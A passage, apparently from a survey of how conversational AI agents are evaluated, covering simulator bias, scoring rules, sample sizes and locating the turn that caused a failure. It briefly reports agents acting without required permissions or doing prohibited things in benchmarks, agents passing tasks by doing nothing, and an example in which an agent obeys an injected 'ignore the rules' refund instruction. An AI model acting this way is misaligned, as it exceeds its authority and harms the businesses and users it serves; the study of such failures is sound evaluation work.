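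In the simplest example, a shop assistant recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the poor one 20%. In the recorded conversations, the assistant recommended each item equally often, so half of the customers bought something. The simulator learns from these conversations, each labelled "bought" or "left", and the evaluator then draws labels in the recorded proportions, half of each.

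Now test a better assistant that always recommends the good item. Its true success rate is 80%. But half of the simulated customers have the label "bought" and buy whatever they are offered, while the other half have the label "left" and leave. The simulated success rate is 50%. The same arithmetic gives 50% for an assistant that always recommends the poor item:

| Assistant | True success | Simulated success |
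|---|---|---|
| Always recommends the good item | 80% | 50% |
| Recommends each item half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Always recommends the poor item | 20% | 50% |

The error wipes out the differences between the assistants, so no comparison could correct it.

The general result compares the probability of a whole conversation in the simulation with its true probability. Write $P_b$ for probabilities in the recorded conversations and $z$ for the label. As before, $h_t$ is the history before the agent's reply $r_t$. Then

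$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\text{conversation})}{P(\text{conversation})} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_b(z \mid h_t)}{P_b(z \mid h_t, r_t)}\right],$$

where the average is over the labels that the complete conversation could receive. Each fraction compares how likely the label was before the agent's reply with how likely it was afterwards. If replies don't affect the label, every fraction is 1 and the simulation is right. In the shop, the good recommendation raises the chance of "bought" from 0.5 to 0.8, so the fraction is 0.625, and the simulation reports $0.8 \times 0.625 = 50\%$. The new agent's own behaviour appears nowhere on the right-hand side. With a fixed history, the recorded agent affects the score through the assistant's turns, and here it does so through the user's.

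Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Give the simulator only facts that were settled before the conversation, such as "has little patience" instead of "ends up frustrated".
- Have it write down the user's current state at each turn, based only on the conversation so far, and then write the message.
- Train it with a description of the agent it is talking to, so that it can learn how users respond to different agents.

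They tested the second and third remedies on conversations with shoe-shop assistants, training on nine assistants and testing on four others. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per message. A simulator trained in the usual way wrote 25.4, and its messages were negative more than twice as often as people's. With both remedies, it wrote 11.8 words and was about as negative as people were. On ordinary chat conversations, the turn-by-turn method corrected message length but not much else. Real users refined a request step by step in 48% of conversations, compared with 29% for simulators trained in the usual way and 30% for those trained with the turn-by-turn method. These tests measured how closely simulators resemble people, so it is still unclear whether the remedies also improve the ranking of agents.

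The problem does not affect briefs written before any conversation, as in τ-bench, but it may affect profiles drawn from recorded sessions. The profiles that helped Dou and colleagues, for example, list which concepts a student struggled with, and the student may have struggled because the tutor explained badly. One of the faults that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted turned a user's annoyance with the original agent into a permanent trait, and the simulator's agreement with the reference ranking fell.

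### Prompting a model or training one on real users

Language models are trained to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to imitate users who type half a sentence and leave. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* therefore trained a separate simulator for each of five people, using 732 to 858 of that person's messages to a role-playing agent. In conversations kept out of training, the simulator wrote the user's next message at each point, and the researchers asked a language model to tell the simulated message from the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose wrongly half the time.

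An ordinary model prompted to play the user fooled the judge in 18% of cases. Adding a profile of the person raised this to 24%, and the five trained simulators averaged 56%. The prompted and trained simulators used different base models, but the trained simulators' base model almost never fooled the judge before training, so the training clearly mattered.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar test as the training signal and then checked the result with 360 human participants. On chat conversations, the participants took the simulator's message for the real one 57% of the time. A rate above 50% means that the simulator's messages look more human than real ones, so a higher rate is not better. The researchers expected this from early experiments and had capped the reward so that the model would gain nothing from exaggerating.

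Training on human text doesn't always help. In the comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, four models that others had trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models in the main results. They had been trained on other kinds of conversation, but here they had to play customers with a detailed errand. Prompted models have the opposite weakness. They stick to a description too closely, which can make them less like real people. When Tennenholtz and colleagues had a model judge how well users' messages matched descriptions of their way of thinking, real people scored 0.72 against their own descriptions, while prompted simulators scored 0.90.

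Passing a human-or-simulator test does not show that a simulator ranks agents correctly. The test in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* uses fixed histories, so the simulator adds one message to a real person's conversation and the conversation ends there. In the benchmark, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier messages for many turns, and its small errors can add up just as an agent's do. All five people had also talked to only one agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but their simulators judged 16. Nobody knows how these people would have reacted to the other 15, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no human ranking of all 16 to compare with.

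Even without these gaps, single messages reveal little about how often a user does something. Suppose people accept a flawed answer 30% of the time, a simulator accepts it 50% of the time, and their replies sound equally natural. A judge that knew both rates and used them perfectly would identify the real message only 60% of the time, and one that didn't know them would have to guess. Yet a simulator that accepts this many more flawed answers could easily change which agent scores higher.

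### Has one bias only replaced another?

The natural objection to interactive evaluation is that it removes the context bias and puts a simulator's bias in its place. To some extent it does. Let $S(\pi)$ be an agent's average score with simulated users and $V(\pi)$ its average with people, and call the difference $\beta(\pi) = S(\pi) - V(\pi)$. Agent A's lead over agent B in the simulation is

$$S(A) - S(B) = \big[V(A) - V(B)\big] + \big[\beta(A) - \beta(B)\big].$$

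As with context bias, an error of the same size in both scores cancels, and one that depends on the agent does not.

Two hypothetical agents show the difference. Agent A makes a mistake in 20% of conversations and agent B in 30%, but when the user objects, A fixes the mistake 20% of the time and B 90% of the time. If users object to a share $p$ of mistakes, an agent with error rate $e$ and repair rate $c$ succeeds in a fraction $1 - e(1 - pc)$ of its conversations.

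| Users | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, who object to 80% of mistakes | 83.2% | 91.6% | B by 8.4 points |
| The same, but 6% of conversations fail through the user's own error | 78.2% | 86.1% | B by 7.9 points |
| A polite simulator, which objects to 30% of mistakes | 81.2% | 78.1% | A by 3.1 points |

Random failures by the simulator, such as a garbled order number, lower both agents' scores but barely change the gap between them. The polite simulator gives agent A almost the right score but still reverses the ranking, because agent B's strength is handling complaints, which this simulator rarely makes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulators tend to move on after mistakes without complaining.

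Other simulator errors may also cancel out when two agents are compared, depending on the error and the agents. Excessive politeness cancels if the agents treat polite and blunt customers alike. Early disclosure does not cancel when one agent asks good questions and the other doesn't. A simulator that resembles only speakers of Standard American English gives a fair comparison if both agents' performance drops equally with other speakers. Nobody has tested whether it does. Favouritism never cancels. Look-ahead bias never does either, because it pulls good and bad agents towards the same score.

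It isn't known which bias is larger in practice. The memory and coding studies that compared rankings from fixed histories and live conversations used simulated users in the live ones, so they had no human standard. A direct comparison would need to test several agents on fixed histories, with a simulator, and with people. Whichever bias is larger, interactive evaluation has the advantage that a better simulator brings the test closer to real use, whereas better-written fixed histories would still leave out the agent's own mistakes.

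Evaluators can look for simulator bias by repeating a test with different simulators. If the leading agent changes, at least one simulator is wrong about which agent is better. If it doesn't, the simulators may still share a fault, since most current ones are too cooperative. Only conversations with people can show whether the ranking is right. A hundred human conversations with one agent estimate $\beta$ for that agent but don't show whether the error cancels when two agents are compared. Fifty with each of the two agents whose order is in doubt give a rougher estimate, but they measure the difference in $\beta$ between the agents, which is what affects the comparison.

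## How is a whole conversation scored, and how many are needed?

In an interactive test, with simulators or people, each conversation produces a different transcript. The evaluator has to score each transcript, then decide whether one agent's higher average could be due to chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* that an agent can answer every question correctly and still fail overall if its replies are confusing or inconsistent, so the score has to cover more than correctness.

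### One conversation under five scoring rules

Suppose a family plans a holiday with an agent over ten exchanges. The agent books the right flights, and its last reply summarizes the bookings correctly. Nine of its replies are good, but in the sixth it wrongly tells the family that they don't need visas, and the airline later refuses to let them board.

| Scoring rule | Result | What decides it |
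|---|---|---|
| Final state of the database | Pass | The bookings match the answer key |
| Required and forbidden elements in the last reply | Pass | The summary has the right dates and prices |
| Rubric applied to the whole transcript | Poor to good | Whether the judge notices the visa error, and how much it counts |
| Average of the turn scores | 90% | Nine replies score 1 and one scores 0 |
| Lowest turn score | 0% | The sixth reply |

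The visa error counts for a tenth of the average. An agent whose ten replies each had a trivial flaw and scored 0.9 would also get 90%, even though the family could still take their holiday. The lowest turn score, which MT-Bench-101 uses, reflects the visa error. But it leaves out the other nine replies, and it tends to be lower for long conversations because every turn is another chance to fail.

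Weighting the turns doesn't help much. Gong and colleagues wanted their weights to reflect the strong influence of early turns on how people perceive a conversation. They give the first two turns 0.10 each and divide the remaining 0.80 equally among the rest. In a ten-turn conversation, every turn then gets 0.10, so the score is a plain average. In a five-turn conversation, the first two turns get 0.10 each and the later ones 0.27 each, which seems to be the opposite of what they intended. They report that the ranking of agents stayed stable when they varied the early weight from 0.05 to 0.15.

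Their results also show that averaged scores can miss large differences between agents. On one of their two sets of user profiles, the averaged empathy scores of all 17 agents except GPT-5.5 were within half a point of one another on a five-point scale. But when a judge read each whole conversation and decided whether the user had reached their goal, the same agents' completion rates ranged from 66% or lower to 89%. GPT-5.5 did worst on both measures.

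A rubric that scores a whole transcript by adding up separate qualities can have the same weakness as an average. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, a language model scores each conversation on five aspects, and correctness makes up 30% of the total. A conversation that ends in a completely wrong answer can therefore still score 0.70. The benchmark also records whether the agent resolved each of the user's requests, so it does not rely on this total alone.

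### Correct outcomes by a forbidden route

Checking the final state of a database takes little effort and leaves little room for opinion, but someone must first write down the correct outcome, and real services usually don't have one on record. The check also doesn't cover how the agent reached that state. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, measures both the outcome and the process. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. Most often they lacked a permission they needed (164 runs), and in 88 runs they did something the rules prohibited.

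Counting rule violations changes which agent looks best. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of its completed runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on outcomes alone but tied for seventh when rule violations also counted. Violations were also more common in harder cases, rising from 11% of completed runs in the easiest to 45% in the hardest.

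In the τ-bench family, estimates of policy violations vary with what counts as a violation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the airline's database broke policy even though the final state was correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successful conversations and more than three quarters of a Mistral model's. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found them in 48 of the 58 conversations where Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score. But one common violation in that study was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol but may not harm the customer. An evaluator who adds procedural checks should separate rules that protect the user from rules about format.

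An agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing. In some of the original τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

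### A model finds the evidence and a rule decides

Most conversations don't change a database, so the evaluator has to judge text. *TurnFlow* divides this job between a language model and a program. In one scenario, the user wants a camera and mentions a firm limit of 750 dollars only after discussing three models. The Canon costs 679 dollars, and the other two cost more than the limit. The verifier works in two steps:

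1. A language model reads the agent's final reply and answers narrow questions about it, such as whether the reply recommends a valid camera and whether it endorses one that is over budget. The prompt tells the model not to decide whether the agent passed.
2. Fixed code applies the scenario's rule to the answers. A rule can require certain elements, accept any of several alternatives, set a threshold, or fail the reply outright for a forbidden element.

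One agent recommended the 899-dollar Fujifilm and suggested buying it used, at a price nobody had mentioned. A judge without a fixed rule might accept this as resourceful, but it fails under the scenario's rule. Since the extracted answers and the rule are both recorded, a researcher who disagrees with a verdict can see whether the problem is in the answers or the rule.

*TurnFlow* reports that the verifier agreed with people on 88% to 90% of cases, depending on which of three language models extracted the evidence. The three models agreed with one another on 92% to 96% of 588 cases. The human comparison used only 50 cases, so the true agreement with people could be from the high 70s to the mid-90s in percentage terms. That agreement may also be lower outside the benchmark, because the benchmark excludes scenarios whose verdict changed in 15 repeated runs of the verifier.

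A verifier error rate of 11% doesn't necessarily change how agents rank. If the verifier wrongly fails 11% of good replies and wrongly passes 11% of bad ones, every lead is multiplied by $1 - 2 \times 0.11 = 0.78$. A real lead of ten points looks like one of 7.8, but the order of the agents stays the same. The order can change if the verifier makes more errors with one agent's style than with another's.

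The rules can also be wrong. Reviewers accepted the criteria as valid in 89 of 100 scenarios. A *TurnFlow*-style test would miss the visa error because the verifier scores only the final reply.

### Good turns don't always make a good conversation

PALATE, the role-play benchmark from *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, scores the same conversations in three ways, which it calls tracks. On the turn track, a judge rates single replies for qualities such as fluency and fidelity to the character. On the session track, the judge reads the whole conversation and also considers whether the plot advances, whether the agent remembers details and whether it goes round in loops. On both tracks the judge gives a separate overall score from 1 to 5. These are the results for six of the 16 agents, with their ranks:

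| Agent | Turn score | Whole-conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.73 (1st) | 4.18 (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.57 (3rd) | 4.32 (1st) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.50 (6th) | 4.02 (4th) |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.28 (joint 8th) | 3.42 (11th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.20 (10th) | 3.90 (6th) |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.39 (14th) | 2.67 (15th) |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.93 across all 16 agents, so turn scores are enough to tell strong agents from weak ones. But the correlation is only 0.66 among the six agents with the best turn scores. For example, GPT-5.4 writes the best individual replies but scores 2.81 for variety over the whole conversation, compared with 3.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

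The third track uses a separate rubric for each of the five users. A language model wrote each rubric from that user's ratings of earlier conversations, and the judge applies it to a reply together with the user's reaction. No agent came first with all five users, and Qwen3-Max came first with one and thirteenth with another.

Only the personal rubric predicted which replies people had liked. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* took pairs of replies from the same conversation that the user had rated differently, and checked whether the judge preferred the one the user had rated higher. It did so 48% of the time with the general turn rubric, which is no better than chance, and 61% of the time with the personal rubric. A high turn score is therefore weak evidence that a particular user enjoyed the reply. The general rubric may still be useful for comparing agents, because all the replies in this test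 came from one agent and differed less than replies from 16 agents would.

### How far judges agree on long transcripts

Whole-conversation scores capture more, but they depend more on who gives them. PALATE's main judge is GPT-5.5. Two other models rescored a sample of the same material, and *Beyond Borrowed Histories* compared the resulting rankings with GPT-5.5's:

| Second judge | Rank correlation, single turns | Rank correlation, whole conversations |
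|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.84 | 0.53 |

Noisier whole-conversation scores may explain some of the gap, since the sample had 20 conversations per agent and 40 single turns. But when the researchers ran the benchmark twice with GPT-5.5 as the judge, its two whole-conversation rankings correlated at 0.97, as high as for single turns. GPT-5.5 therefore ranks the agents consistently on whole conversations, and the two other judges rank them differently. Both of those judges were also among the 16 agents, which could have affected their rankings.

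Judges agree much better when they check written criteria. Researchers often report this as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected from two judges who guess with the same proportions of passes and fails. *TurnFlow*'s 89% becomes about 0.77 if the audited cases had the same share of passes as the larger set. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, six models and human graders checked replies against written rubric items, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.87. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge with a list of subgoals, though it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the figure. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), three judges made 77,481 item-by-item decisions about multi-turn dialogues. One judge was three to four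 points more lenient than the others, but their rankings of the agents correlated at 0.98 or more.

How closely a model's scores match people's may depend less on the length of the transcript than on the question the model is asked. *iOSWorld* (2026) had a model read the full record of 128 runs by a phone agent and check written criteria. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.85, and its errors were about evenly split between too lenient and too strict. When *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared model and human ratings of 30 emotional-support dialogues, kappa was 0.57 for one version of an agent and 0.19 for another. The 0.19 is less bad than it looks, since the model and human ratings were identical 87% of the time. Nearly all the human ratings were high, so much of that agreement could be expected by chance, which kappa discounts.

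People are not a perfect standard either. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) had models and human annotators count how many turns an agent needed to recover from an error. Models often gave less than one turn, perhaps because they counted only the turn with the fix, but the annotators also found the count hard. For the visa conversation, most judges would probably give the same answer to "Did the agent give correct entry requirements?" but not to "How good was this conversation overall?" However, someone has to think of the visa question beforehand.

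### Succeeding every time

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Yao and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that all $k$ independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then pass^k is the average of $p_i^k$. Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds.

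Suppose two agents each have a plain success rate of 50%. The first always passes half of the tasks and never passes the others, so its pass^4 is also 50%. The second passes each task half of the time, so its pass^4 is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. A company can identify the tasks that the first agent always fails and send them to a human, but the second agent could fail on any task.

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task $n$ times and counts the successes $c$. The estimate for the task is the share of all sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^4 is $15/70$, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate of 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

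In the original τ-bench, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have passed some tasks nearly every time. Newer agents still differ widely in how consistently they pass the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3 solved 94% of them at least once but only 18% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58%, and second on passing all 20, with 47%.

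An agent can have a consistent pass^k without being competent. The agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks for every $k$. For large $k$, pass^k also depends on the reliability of the simulated user, because its errors accumulate over repeated attempts. In the review by Barres and colleagues, the simulator made the task impossible in 12% of retail conversations. If such errors occur at random, even a perfect agent would pass all eight attempts at a task only $0.88^8$, or 36%, of the time.

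### How many scenarios does a comparison need?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's scenarios as a random sample of those its designers could have written. If an agent passes a share $p$ of $n$ scenarios, the standard error of its pass rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an agent that passes half of 200 scenarios, this is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±7 points.

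For the lead of one agent over another, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two agents' results on the same scenarios. If the results are independent, two agents that each pass about half of 200 scenarios have a standard error of 5 points for their difference. If the results correlate at 0.5, it is 3.5 points. A lead of eight points is then statistically significant, whereas with independent results it is not.

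Pairing helps because scenarios that both agents pass, or both fail, don't show which is better. If the agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, they differ on about 50 of the 200 scenarios. If A wins 32 of these and B wins 18, A leads by seven percentage points, which is just statistically significant. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses to compare which tasks an agent solves every time under different settings. Interactive tests can use pairing too, since both agents face the same scenarios even though their conversations differ.

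The same formula gives the number of scenarios needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, when each agent runs each scenario once and passes about half:

| Real lead | Results correlate at 0.5 | Independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 200 | about 400 |
| 5 points | about 800 | about 1,600 |
| 2 points | about 4,900 | about 9,800 |

Few interactive benchmarks are large enough to detect a lead of five points this way. In *TurnFlow*, the first-placed agent passed 292 of 490 scenarios and the second passed 288, a difference too small to be a basis for choosing between them.

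The formulas become unreliable with small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against them for fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if an agent passes all of 20 scenarios, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an agent with a true pass rate of 86% would pass all 20 about one time in 20.

### What repeats can and can't reduce

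When writing 800 scenarios is too expensive, evaluators often run a smaller set several times. How much this helps depends on where the variation comes from. Scenarios differ in how well they suit each agent, the same agent can pass and fail the same scenario on different runs, and another simulator might favour a different agent. Suppose each agent runs each of $n$ scenarios $K$ times, with the runs divided evenly among $M$ simulators. The variance of the measured lead is then roughly

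$$\frac{V_{\text{scenario}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{nK} + \frac{V_{\text{simulator}}}{M}.$$

| What the evaluator adds | Scenario variation | Run variation | Simulator variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenarios | Falls | Falls | Stays |
| More runs of the same scenarios | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| More simulators, same number of runs | Stays | Stays | Falls |

Miller works out a case in which the agent's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across scenarios. Running each scenario twice instead of once cuts the variance of the agent's score by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds. With 200 scenarios, four runs each bring the standard error down from 3.5 to 2.5 points. Running 800 different scenarios once each, which takes the same number of conversations, would bring it down to 1.8.

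Repeats are more valuable for comparing two agents, because pairing already removes the variation in scenario difficulty that they share. If the agents in Miller's example found exactly the same scenarios hard, all the remaining variation in their difference would come from the runs. Their single-run results would still correlate at only one third, because chance affects each agent's runs separately. With 200 scenarios, the standard error of the difference would be 4.1 points, and running each scenario four times per agent would halve it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that in paired comparisons, variation between runs is typically larger than variation between questions.

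The best data on run variation come from coding agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, according to this experiment's power analysis, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. These numbers apply to gains on the same 500 tasks and don't show whether a gain would carry over to other tasks.

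Some agents need far fewer repeats. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks every time and never fully solved six, so only two gave mixed results. A weaker agent in *AgentLens* (2026) gave mixed results on 16 of 32 scenario variants. Evaluators can run a small pilot to see how often results are mixed before paying for more runs. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, is not a good substitute for repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting, and Miller warns that it changes the behaviour under test.

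Adding scenarios or runs does not reduce the error from using a single simulator. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes the simulator as part of the measuring apparatus. Changing the simulator moved one agent's score by nine points in the test by Seshadri and colleagues, and the size of the shift can depend on the agent. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing emotions, each of two simulators gave a higher score to its own underlying model.

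Suppose that switching to a different simulator would typically change the lead by two points. With 200 scenarios and a standard error of 3.5 points from other sources, including the simulator's effect raises the total standard error only to 4.0. With 2,000 scenarios, the standard error from other sources falls to 1.1 points, but the total is still 2.3, about twice what the usual formula gives.

The choice of judge has the same effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that, in two applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt were 53% to 70% too small, and that the understatement got worse with more data. An evaluator who already has many scenarios should therefore spend the next part of the budget on a second simulator and a second judge.

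### Why ten turns are not ten observations

A test of 100 conversations with ten turns each has 1,000 replies to score, but these replies are not independent, so $n$ in the formula should not be 1,000. The replies in one conversation share a scenario and a user, and each depends on the replies before it. If the agent misunderstands the request in its second turn, the next eight replies may all be wrong for that reason.

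If every conversation has $m$ turns and the scores of any two turns in it have correlation $r$, the variance of the average score is $1 + (m-1)r$ times what it would be if the turns were independent. With ten turns and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so 1,000 replies from 100 conversations carry about as much information as 270 independent replies. If half of the replies pass, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.6. If the correlation is 1, the test has only 100 independent observations, however long the conversations are.

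Miller calls such groups of related items clusters and gives a standard error formula that accounts for them. On a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. When conversations are of equal length, a simpler method is to average the turn scores within each conversation and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Repeated runs of the same scenario also belong in one cluster.

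The right way to cluster conversations depends on the claim. Each agent in PALATE held 100 conversations, but with simulations of only five people. Those conversations provide a fair amount of evidence about whether an agent does better with these five users, but the sample size is only five for the claim that it does better with users in general.

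## When a conversation fails, which turn caused it?

In an interactive test, the agent writes every assistant turn, so it can't have inherited errors from a fixed history. But a single pass or fail result doesn't show which turn caused a failure, and the failure often becomes visible only in a later turn.

In the τ-bench conversation with Yusuf Rossi, the failure appears when the shop's system rejects the thermostat exchange and the agent transfers Rossi to a human. The agent had contributed to it earlier by using the order's only exchange on the keyboard without asking about other items. The simulator also contributed by mentioning only one of the two items in its brief.

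*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives another example. A customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call causes the harm, but the agent had already decided to make it in the previous step.

Checking the last reply may therefore come too late. In one experiment with *TurnFlow*, agents reviewed their final reply and could revise it before scoring. In scenarios where a user's plan grows beyond their means, the agents revised 60% of their drafts, but none of the failures became passes.

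### Measuring the effect of a turn

To find out whether a turn caused a failure, an evaluator can change that turn, rerun the rest of the conversation and compare the outcomes. Some debugging tools work this way. DoVer, for example, restores a run at a suspected step, edits the plan or a message there and lets the run continue (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, 2026).

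Let $Y$ be 1 if the conversation succeeds and 0 if it fails. After history $h_t$, the agent wrote reply $r_t$, and the evaluator replaces it with $r'$. The effect of the change is the difference in expected outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_t, r'] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_t, r_t].$$

The result depends on the choice of $r'$. It can be a better reply, a neutral placeholder, or a fresh reply that the same agent writes after the same history.

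Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compare the agent with itself. They restart a coding agent many times from different points in a failed run and estimate its chance of success from each. The effect of a step is the drop in that chance. Because a failed run ends with a chance of zero, the drops add up to the chance the agent had at the start. In a conversation, the chance can also drop at a user message. With invented numbers, Rossi's conversation might look like this:

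| Event | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation starts | 60% | |
| Rossi mentions only the keyboard | 45% | −15 points |
| The agent files the keyboard exchange | 0% | −45 points |
| The system rejects the thermostat exchange | 0% | none |
| The agent transfers Rossi to a human | 0% | none |

A quarter of the loss comes from the simulator's message and the rest from the agent's decision to file, so the two visible signs of failure add nothing to the loss.

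This measure compares the agent with itself, so it can find occasional mistakes, but it can identify the wrong turn if the agent makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the agent always files an exchange as soon as a customer has chosen an item. Its chance of success then falls to zero when Rossi mentions only the keyboard, and filing the exchange doesn't lower it further because the agent was certain to file it. To expose this habit, the evaluator has to replace the filing with a better reply, such as "Is there anything else from this order?"

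Rerunning from an early turn also lets the agent redo every later turn. If a rerun from Rossi's greeting succeeds, the agent's original first reply didn't necessarily cause the failure, because the agent may have remembered to ask about other items later in the rerun. Shah therefore looks for the latest turn at which a new decision still clearly improves the outcome, which in the table is the filing.

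Two turns can also cause a failure together. Suppose an agent writes down the wrong delivery date and later skips a check that would have caught it. Correcting either turn would prevent the failure, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average a turn's effect over different combinations of keeping or rerunning the other turns. In an artificial case where a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero. Shah has validated it only on artificial cases.

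### Why one rerun is not enough

An agent can act differently each time it runs, so a rerun may succeed even if changing an action made no difference. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare each change with a placebo. They restore a failed run to a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. They then repeat the procedure with the original action as the placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates. When they went back to a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

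A method without a placebo can identify harmless steps as causes. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any of several replacements leads to success. If each replacement at a harmless step had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, five replacements would produce at least one success 80% of the time.

Even with a placebo, a few reruns may not be enough to detect a large effect. If the chance of success falls from 50% to 20% at some turn, the standard error of the measured drop is about 23 points with eight reruns on each side and 11 points with 32. Eight failures don't prove that a conversation can no longer succeed either, because an agent with a 30% chance of success would fail all eight reruns about 6% of the time. Shen and colleagues declare a point of no return only after 24 reruns, when they can be reasonably confident that the chance of success is below 15%.

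### Replacing replies with "Acknowledged"

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* measures how an agent's earlier replies affect its last one. The researchers used sharded conversations, in which the user reveals an instruction bit by bit. In each finished conversation, they replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models and six kinds of task, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

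This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that require function calls and fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because a model that can't see its earlier code has no draft to improve. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose. On tasks graded pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures became passes and 195 of 1,329 passes became failures. Deleting an agent's earlier replies is therefore a poor general remedy.

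"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than most replies, so the gain could have come from the shorter history. To test this, the researchers repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one. The content of the earlier replies must matter, although repeating "Acknowledged" also makes for an unusual history.

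The researchers then replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite everything after it. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the complete instruction at once. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score, and in 100 of those 151, more than one did. Most individual replacements had no effect:

| Effect of replacing one reply | Share of replies |
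|---|---|
| Final score improved | 31.5% |
| No change | 57.6% |
| Final score fell | 10.8% |

The effect of replacing a reply was almost unrelated to how far the reply was from the final request (a correlation of −0.005), so looking near the end of the conversation doesn't help to find the harmful replies.

The 63.7% probably overstates how often a particular reply was to blame. Each conversation had about six replacements, so it had about six chances to succeed by luck. If each replacement had a 10% chance of passing for unrelated reasons, 47% of failures would contain at least one pass. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the actual figure was 48.4%. When the researchers ran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects three times each, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time, even at a temperature of zero.

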